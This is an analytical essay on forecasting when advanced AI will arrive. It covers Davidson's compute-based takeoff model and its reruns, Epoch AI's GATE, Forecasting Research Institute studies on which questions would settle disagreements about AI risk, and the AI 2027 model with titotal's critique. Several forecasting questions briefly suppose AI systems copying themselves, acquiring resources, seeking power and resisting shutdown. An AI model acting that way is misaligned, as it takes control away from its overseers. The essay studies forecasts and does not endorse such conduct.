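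With the training requirement held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to help with the research. Two people could therefore agree on the date of AGI but expect very different amounts of warning.

Another choice, letting AIs think for longer in place of some training, brought the forecast date of AGI about five years closer. Davidson also followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. This input turned out to be the most wrong, but the report had already estimated its effect, noting that a faster rate would shorten timelines by 2 to 5 years.

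### Running the model again with newer data

Davidson's report gives 2043 as the median of its simulations and 2044 as his single best guess, but people usually quote 2040, which comes from the interactive version. According to Sarma and colleagues, analyses with updated trends give central estimates around 2030. The model's new medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s, depending on the settings.

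John Crox's rerun, which also supplied the report card on Cotra's inputs, shows what caused the ten-year difference. He entered the faster growth in compute and algorithms that Epoch AI had measured, and he replaced the training requirement with a figure based on what AI could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had an effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson's settings put six orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so a little over five remained, which gave a requirement of about 2×10^32 FLOP.

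| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

(Crox's overall average of 2030 is later because it includes scenarios in which growth slows down.)

The lower requirement shifted the date most, and it depends on a figure that Crox conceded was hard to ground in evidence. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Davidson's settings put two of the six orders of magnitude between 1% and 20%. If each doubling of the automated share takes an equal part of those two, 1% and 10% are about one and a half orders of magnitude apart, which is only a year and a half at the roughly tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured. The width of the gap is a bigger worry, since nobody has seen AI cross it. Widening it from six orders of magnitude to eight would add two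 years at the same rate, and more if growth slowed first.

Crox's method is still an improvement on comparing AI with brains, because forecasters can use current automation to update their estimate every year. With the biological requirement, they had no evidence to track until AGI arrived.

### GATE and the economics of investment

Davidson called his assumptions about investment "hacky". In his model, spending grows at one set of rates before wake-up and another afterwards, and nobody decides whether more AI is worth paying for. Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, includes investment in a model of the whole economy. According to Epoch AI (2026), investment in AI hardware and research leads to more automation, which raises productivity and makes further investment possible.

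In GATE, growth could become explosive, with more than a fifth of the world's yearly output reinvested in AI, even when investors are unsure how much work AI can ever automate. Davidson capped spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP, and chip research at another 1%. These categories are narrower than GATE's total, but the contrast suggests that a forecaster's assumptions about reasonable spending can greatly limit a model's results.

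With its median parameters, GATE puts AGI in 2034. It takes its training requirement from the same biological approach as Cotra and Davidson, so it is not independent support for a date in the 2030s. Someone would have to run both models with the same training requirement and growth rates to find out what the new economics contributed, because the two dates alone can't show it. Epoch AI considers GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of, but says the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data and tuned to give realistic predictions. That makes 2034 a weak forecast, though GATE may still be useful for studying how investment and automation affect each other.

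### Do the automation guesses decide everything?

Sarma and colleagues object that the rate at which AI automates research tasks, and the ceiling on how many it can automate, are very uncertain and dominate the output of Davidson's model. This is mostly fair, because the training requirement and the gap came top of his own ranking, and together they determine how much automation a given amount of compute allows. But "dominate" is a little strong for the date, which moved by more than five years when Crox reran the model with measured growth rates and the same automation parameters.

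Their other complaint is that nobody has systematically replicated the model or tried hard to find its flaws. They want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions and compare the predictions with what happens, as people do with climate models. Crox compared the inputs with what happened, using the existing web page and his own spreadsheets. Kannegieter wrote an outside review with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged its publication. Neither rebuilt the model from its equations to see whether it gives the same answers, which should be possible because a mathematical description is public.

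The people involved also have close professional ties. Epoch AI coded Davidson's model, collected the data used to correct it and built GATE, and in January 2026 it listed Davidson and Cotra among the four members of its board. These ties are another reason to want outsiders to replicate the work, though they are not evidence of an error.

Even careful readers can interpret the model's forecast differently. Sarma and colleagues describe takeoff in Davidson's model as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI, but the three years he forecast end at human-level AI. He treated the step to superintelligence as a separate question and guessed that it would take less than a year.

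### Does an interactive page bring people closer?

One early user of the model reported a run in which AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with a runaway acceleration in mid-2028. He had expected the acceleration at about that time, and he tentatively adopted the numbers because they were close to a story he had already written. He may have been right, but using the model hadn't changed his mind. With this many uncertain parameters, a reader can get almost any date without entering an absurd value. Davidson's own simulations gave dates from 2025 to beyond 2100.

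The model is better at showing which opinions conflict. Davidson argues that three beliefs many people would like to hold are incompatible: that AI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year before AGI, that AGI won't take an extremely large amount of training, and that decades will pass between the two. AI that valuable would attract huge investment and speed up research, so training runs would grow enough to meet a moderate requirement within about ten years. Someone who accepts the model's structure has to give up one of the three beliefs. Similarly, he thinks that a world without AGI in 2060 probably needs both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap, so a sceptic who holds only one of those views would have to explain why they still expect no AGI by then.

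This kind of pressure affects each person separately. To help two people agree, the page needs inputs that neither of them chooses. Growth in compute is now close to being such an input, because forecasters with different views take it from the same source. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) told Epoch AI that timelines are a key crux for the foundation's AI grants, and that Epoch AI's reports often supply the parameter values for the foundation's updated analysis.

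The automated share of research is much harder to measure. The early user's run predicted a share of 4% in 2024 and 32% in 2026, which others could in principle have checked. But Davidson warned in the *Takeoff speeds report* that most of his measures of AI capability were "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". He recommended GDP only as a supplement, because economic signs may appear long after the dangerous capabilities. Two users can therefore look at the same AI systems, estimate the share at 5% and 30%, and both keep their settings.

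## Testing which questions would settle a disagreement

Anyone choosing which evidence to track would like to know in advance whether it will change people's forecasts. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues described in a 2022 report, was an early attempt to organise the disagreements about advanced AI. They drew the debate as a diagram of linked claims. One claim might be that AI will improve in sudden jumps, with arrows leading to claims it makes more or less likely, and eventually to outcomes such as a catastrophe. A reader who rejected a conclusion could follow the arrows back to the claims it depended on.

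The project's software could also take probabilities, but its main product was the map. Two people can learn from a map like this that sudden jumps matter to their disagreement, but not whether the question is worth a year of their time. "Will AI improve in sudden jumps?" is also too vague to answer by a set date.

In two studies published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify this by asking people how far the answer to a specific question would change their minds. Both studies are about the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100, not about when AI will reach some capability. Most of the questions that scored well don't apply to timelines, but the method can also be used for timelines because it works for any forecast stated as a probability, such as Cotra's 15% for transformative AI by 2036.

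### Two months of argument

In a tournament that the Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political questions that resolve within a year or two. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk.

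Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by giving 22 people much more time. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of this second group.

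The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's positions and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

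| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

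Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing everybody would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to give AI safe goals. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than two months.

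Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A timeline model that stopped at human-level cognitive work could therefore miss most of their disagreement.

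### Putting a number on a question

Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidate cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. People spent about ten minutes on each question, and the researchers then chose four for an hour's work.

For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and their forecast of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated each participant's forecast if the answer was no, using the fact that a consistent person's present forecast is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is.

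From these numbers they calculated the *value of information*, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast:

VOI = P(yes) × D(forecast after yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast after no, forecast now)

D(q, p) = q × log10(q/p) + (1 − q) × log10((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between an old probability p and a new one q. It is zero if the forecast doesn't change.

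Suppose someone's forecast is 20%. They think a question has a 30% chance of a yes, which would raise their forecast to 40%, and a no would lower it to about 11%. (As a check, 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% gives 20%.) D is then 0.0454 for a yes and 0.0114 for a no, so

VOI = 0.3 × 0.0454 + 0.7 × 0.0114 = 0.0216

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divided it by the highest value that any question could have for that person. The best possible question is one whose answer reveals whether the catastrophe happens. For someone whose forecast is 20%, that question would be worth 0.217, so the question in the example is worth about 10% of the maximum. Even with a score of only 10%, the example question would either double the forecast or nearly halve it.

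Dividing by the maximum also makes it possible to compare people who start from very different forecasts. By this measure, a sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 0.2% has changed their mind more than someone who goes from 15% to 18%, even though the sceptic's change is much smaller in percentage points.

The formula gives low scores to questions about dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen. If the person in the example gave a question a 1% chance of a yes, but a yes would raise their forecast from 20% to 90%, the question would score about 2% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags". One was a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. These incidents would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave them about a 0.2% chance.

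A question can be informative to two people without bringing them together, because both may move in the same direction or one may move away from the other. The researchers therefore also calculated the *value of discrimination*, which compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they can expect to be once they know the answer:

VOD = gap now − (P(yes) × gap after yes + P(no) × gap after no)

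They measured the gap by calculating how much each person's accuracy score would improve by switching to the other's forecast if the other turned out to be right. The calculation also has to account for the two people assigning different probabilities to a yes. A positive result means the two people should expect to converge, and a negative result means they should expect to diverge.

In the researchers' illustration, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes transformative economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The question about growth scores 99.3% of the maximum because their disagreement about extinction comes entirely from their disagreement about whether the growth will happen.

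This works only because Alice and Bob expect different answers, which is the first test of a good indicator in the opening section. If they both gave a question a 30% chance of a yes, Alice's two possible later forecasts would average out to her present one, and Bob's to his, so the average distance between their forecasts could not be smaller than it is today.

### What would move each group

The table lists some of the questions due to be answered by 2030. The last two columns show the median value of information as a share of the maximum.

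| Question | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptics | Value to concerned | Value to sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecast of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster's forecast of extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
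| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The question about evaluators did the most to narrow the gap. It gave METR, then called ARC Evals, as an example of an organisation that might reach such a conclusion. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the difference between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast only from 0.1% to 1%, so most of the narrowing has to come from the concerned group, who would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding.

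The groups disagreed much more sharply about whether the US would require testing, with one putting the probability at 80% and the other at 10%, yet the answer had no informational value for the median person on either side. A question can only bring the groups' forecasts closer together if they expect different answers and the answer affects the forecast in dispute.

Economic growth failed as an indicator for the same reason. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and extinction, and they did not find growth of 4% a year very surprising. People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive would have much more reason to track growth if they used Cotra's original definition of the term, which is about economic growth.

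A question's wording also affected its score. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power and resist shutdown as a means to other goals. But a question about whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this tendency scored zero, and one participant remarked that it would not be very difficult to demonstrate. Researchers learn little when AI passes a threshold that everyone expected it to pass.

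Each group's most informative question was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would not have changed their views at all if the alignment researchers had become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. That reaction is reasonable, but a change of mind within the group is a poor indicator, because someone has to change their mind first and the others still don't know what evidence to look for.

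One reason no question did better is that 2030 is a long way from 2100. A sceptic at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect their forecast to rise much, because if they saw a more than 10% chance of it reaching 1%, it should already be above 0.1%. The two sides may also have had different ideas of what a yes would look like. Asked about AI resisting shutdown, a worried person might think of a system defying a government, while a sceptic might think of a laboratory result that counts only on a technicality.

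The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This can't be a strict rule, since Alice and Bob disagree by 39 points and there is a question that would greatly reduce their disagreement. It is plausible for people who have argued for years, because they have had time to look into the obvious questions.

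The scores are also rough. Each group had only eleven people, most of the forecasts took ten minutes, and nobody forecast the combined effect of several surprising answers. The low values don't rule out better questions.

### Getting questions out of experts

In *Conditional Trees*, the Institute's other study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to find questions that would settle a disagreement. Their starting point was that forecasting research had put great effort into accuracy and comparatively little into deciding what to forecast.

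They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then looked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. By default, the interviewer asked for an event by 2030, then one by 2050 assuming the first had happened, and then one by 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which every branch has a probability and every path ends in a revised forecast. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their questions ranked among the most valuable.

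A team of question writers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions for a yes. They adjusted thresholds to avoid answers that were almost certain in advance. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used the resulting scores, among other criteria, to choose a shorter list of questions to consider for about 20 minutes each.

For comparison, the researchers had the same superforecasters rate ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting website, chosen mainly because they had attracted the most users. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

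The best interview question scored 6.3% of the maximum, and the best popular question scored 0.28%. The interview question was whether AI would unintentionally cause more than a million deaths by 2050 and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger.

The ninefold figure probably overstates the interview questions' advantage somewhat. Most of them had already been selected for informativeness, partly by the same eight people, while the popular questions had been selected for popularity. People on forecasting websites also choose questions because they find them interesting, and rarely because the answers bear on extinction.

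A single participant could also change the averages greatly. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It scored 3.6% on average, but one superforecaster's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of the original 0.1% came from scenarios in which it did. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer, reasoning that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group.

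Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative, and they did badly. As a check, the researchers had included a question about AI buying goods and services by itself, drawn at random from the bottom half of the rankings. The experts rated it second among the questions for 2030. There seems to be no good way to choose indicators for other people without asking them.

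The study also asked whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. This question was worth 4.2% of the maximum to the experts, though only four of them answered it, and 0.14% to the superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance of a yes at about 53%, but on average a yes would not have changed their forecast of extinction. If these answers are typical, most of the disagreement about risk would remain even if a timeline model persuaded everyone of the same date.

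Seven of the superforecasters later considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its earlier level if all four turned out badly, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Several modest indicators can therefore be worth watching together even if none would settle much alone.

Nobody yet knows whether people will revise their forecasts as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the four most informative questions to the public in August 2024, but most of the answers are years away. Meanwhile, forecasts have changed for other reasons. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled the probability they gave to extinction, perhaps because of the news or because they had thought through the combinations.

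### Applying the method to dates

A conditional tree is a small parameterised model. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of someone else's forecast and entering one's own probabilities to see what results, much as a reader does on the web page for Davidson's model. The tree has the advantage that its parameters are the probabilities of events people will eventually be able to check, whereas nobody will be able to observe directly the returns to software research, which is a parameter in Davidson's model.

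However, a tree has no mechanism for calculating forecasts, so people have to supply a forecast for every combination of answers. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024. A model with equations calculates all the forecasts from a few numbers.

A timeline modeller can therefore get the conditional forecasts from the simulations and doesn't have to ask anyone. Take the one-line model from the opening section, with a present horizon of 1 hour, a doubling time anywhere from 4 to 7 months and a threshold anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Half of the runs reach the milestone within 63.5 months. Two questions might be worth asking:

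| Question | Chance of milestone within 63.5 months after yes | After no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the horizon above 2.1 hours in six months? | 87% | 13% | 44% |
| Is the threshold below about 3,200 hours? | 63% | 37% | 5% |

Measuring the horizon is nearly nine times as informative as learning the answer about the threshold, and the measurement is available in six months. It also scores far higher than anything in the two studies of risk, because in this model the horizon lies directly on the path to the milestone.

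The 44% is too optimistic for real use because it assumes a perfect measurement and a constant doubling time. Anyone who doubts either assumption should expect to learn less. The figure also applies to a person whose uncertainty spans this whole range of views. But for the invented forecasters A and C, who disagree only about the threshold, the second question is the useful one.

### Forecasts from a panel

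A group can also agree on what to forecast without sharing a model. Since June 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words in total explaining their answers.

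The panel provides dated forecasts of the same defined quantities from many people, which anyone can score later. Repeating a question shows whether opinions have changed, and the written explanations give some idea why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey of April and May 2026, which was the first to repeat a question from the panel's opening round. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

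One of the new questions asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires more reliability. Panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, METR's chart already showed a model at 3.1 hours.

The public's median was thus out of date with almost eight months of the year left. The experts' median of 3.4 hours would be right only if the horizon, already at 3.1 hours, grew so slowly through December that it would take nearly five years to double. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. Measurements of the horizon are noisy, and some panellists may have answered before the May result came out, so this doesn't prove that they misjudged the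 trend. Still, an early miss on a question that can be checked should prompt a forecaster to review their other answers.

Without a shared model, it is unclear which answers those are. A panellist who forecast 3.4 hours may have expected slower progress or looked at an old chart, and may not have used the horizon at all when thinking about AGI. Panellists have also answered questions about parts of such a model. An earlier survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI speeding up its own development, the loop at the centre of Davidson's work. But no equation connects a panellist's answer on that subject to their date for AGI.

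The panel's dates depend heavily on how the organisers frame the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) criticises an earlier question that asked panellists to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no suitable option.

In the 2026 survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, well after the dates around 2030 that updated compute-based models give. The survey's definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panellists have to agree that it does. The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both of the experts' median views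 would therefore give only a 40% chance to AGI by 2050, and would put the even-odds date after 2050.

The definition probably explains part of the difference, but it may not explain all of it. Davidson's milestone, AI that could readily perform every cognitive task, is about as demanding, and Crox's rerun of Davidson's model still gave an average of 2030. The experts may expect slower growth in effective compute, a higher training requirement, or some obstacle that the model leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them which factors would enable or block AGI, so their reasons are available, but somebody would have to put the experts' numbers into a model to find out how many years each reason accounts for.

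## The AI 2027 timeline model and its critics, 2025

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a leading AI company automates all its coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Unlike the panel's dates, the accompanying forecast came with a model that anyone could run. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a few of them ran the timeline model, about 300 lines of code, and found mistakes in it.

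The group began writing the story in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2027, and did not use the model to generate the story's dates. Moving the story to a later year would have required a lot of rewriting. Eli Lifland, who did much of the modelling, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the forecast mainly explained the group's reasoning. By publication, Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median for automated coding was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

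### Two ways to forecast a superhuman coder

The milestone was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* requires it to finish tasks in a thirtieth of the engineer's time. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forum copy of the forecast, says it must be able to carry out experiments but does not require it to choose them.

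The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then about 15 minutes for the best public model. Each run draws a doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months, and a threshold horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimate for that threshold was ten years of human work, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. The program calculates when the horizon will reach the threshold, then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It then shortens the total to account for AI helping with the research. With Lifland's parameters, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

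The forecasters preferred a more complicated version, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best human score on those tasks, then adds time for each gap between the tasks and real work, such as larger codebases and the lack of ready-made tests. With Lifland's parameters, the median forecast was December 2028.

### Growth that becomes infinite

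Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in the horizon, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster, *superexponential* case, each doubling takes a fixed fraction d of the time of the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) months. The invented forecaster D in the opening section assumed that d is below 1. The April model set d at 0.9, so with T at 4.5 months the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at about the start of 2029.

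The table compares the two kinds of growth, starting from 15 minutes and assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out AI's help with research and the months added at the end for cost and speed.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 148 | 44 |
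| Infinite | infinite | never | 45 |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference shifts the forecast by 28 months under exponential growth but only 8 under superexponential growth, so assuming superexponential growth removes most of the effect of not knowing the right threshold.

The date depends heavily on T and d. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median for d was 0.92, and the group's estimate of the doubling time, T, had risen to between 5.5 and 6 months. With d at 0.92 and T at 6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 75 months instead of 45.

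### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast's write-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and more fully late that year, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal $500 for the mistakes the critique had identified.

titotal's main objection was that nobody had justified this particular curve. One of the original arguments for it was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really is, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

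titotal also asked what could cause such rapid growth near the end. At the median settings, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Companies could not add much computing power or data in that time, and the model accounts for AI's help with research separately.

Lifland answers that the horizon is measured in human working time, so AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential, as METR had argued in its original paper. He also thinks that 1,000-year and 2,000-year tasks require much the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so AI that can do one is close to being able to do the other.

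He imagines human coders working 100 times faster, so that they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for a task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that held for tasks of every length, their 80% horizon would be infinite.

This is a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential, but it doesn't show that the acceleration starts at 15 minutes or that d is 0.9. Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps in the horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for d. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7. He therefore intuitively expected most of the acceleration at horizons of weeks or more, and a constant d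 makes too much of it happen earlier. He kept the formula because he found no equally simple one that fitted better. He told AXRP that he gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90% in the group's later model.

METR had measured only eleven models, too few to settle the shape of the curve. Two accelerating curves drawn by titotal fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. By finding different justifications for ignoring inconvenient data points, titotal also produced six forecasts, ranging from less than a year to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for their curve. They rejected the complaint that the model had too many parameters for so little data, because leaving factors out would have meant accounting for them by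 intuition.

A later measurement was just as ambiguous. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from February, when Anthropic released the 15-minute model, the doubling time was about 7 months, in line with METR's long-term trend. Counting from the start of April, when the forecast came out, it was about 5 months. (The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives about 4 months for the second figure, apparently because of a slip in counting the months.)

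titotal also noticed that the formula for the infinite point, T/(1 − d), doesn't contain the present horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median did move, to 2035, since the exponential runs now had much further to go.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If the horizon started at 1 minute, almost four doublings below 15 minutes, the doubling time would have to start at about 6.8 months to fall to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reached 15 minutes. The forecast would then be 23 months later. This correction is sensible, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to the doubling time. With d at 0.9, every month added to today's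 doubling time delays the infinite point by ten months, and the GPT-5 result shows how hard that doubling time is to measure.

### The bug and the graph

titotal found the most serious coding error by running the model backwards. The model multiplies the speed of software research by a factor m, which was about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's estimate, would be 8.5 with a superhuman coder. The code took the geometric mean of the two as the value halfway there:

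m = √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain over research without AI, which is m − 1:

m = 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The program averages m with 1 because AI does not speed up the growth of computing power. It therefore calculated that AI would be progressing at 2.03 times the 2024 rate halfway to a superhuman coder, whereas Lifland had intended 1.43 times. Running the code back to 2022 gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had made researchers much slower.

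Correcting the bug moved the median 9 months later. The corrected superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better, but the corrected exponential curve fitted the earliest points worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they hadn't checked it before publication.

The critique also covered presentation. A widely shared graph showed new AI models landing near a steep curve that someone had drawn separately from the forecasting model, though readers could easily take it for the model's output. The curve made each doubling 15% faster than the last instead of 10%, and the group later found a bug in its code too. Kokotajlo had posted the graph as weak support for the forecast. He and Lifland apologised, but argued the graph had understated their case, because the model's central run predicted lower horizons for 2025, which the new results would have beaten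 by more. They also thought the results were mainly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether the doublings were speeding up.

The RE-Bench version had a similar problem. Its write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the curve had informed those dates. They clarified the text and later dropped RE-Bench. They also added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. titotal made a mistake here too, claiming that the write-up omitted the hand-entered dates, but withdrew the claim.

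With all the corrections and improvements suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the group's own, the time-horizon version's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Is a weak model better than none?

titotal thought that people shouldn't base decisions on a model without either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to data, and declined to offer an alternative. The critique recommends plans that would still work if AI developed very differently from what anyone expects.

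Lifland replied that people can't avoid assumptions about timelines. For example, a student deciding whether to go to law school has to invest a lot now for benefits spread over a career. Ignoring AGI because it is too speculative amounts to assuming it is far away. Being extremely uncertain doesn't help much either, because that could mean thinking AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance during a three-year course, or taking the short timelines of AI company staff somewhat seriously, which gives a much higher chance.

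Some readers of the critique argued that a bad model can be worse than none. One mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and a paper on government debt that helped to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error. In both cases, people probably trusted the model more than they would have trusted a hunch. titotal had similarly seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*.

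The forecasters did not fully trust their model. Lifland's own median of 2030 was later than the median from either version, mainly because he expected factors left out of the model to cause delays. At the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. The model was useful to him because he knew how much to discount its results, but most visitors to the website could not know this. The warning about intuitive judgement came only after the critique.

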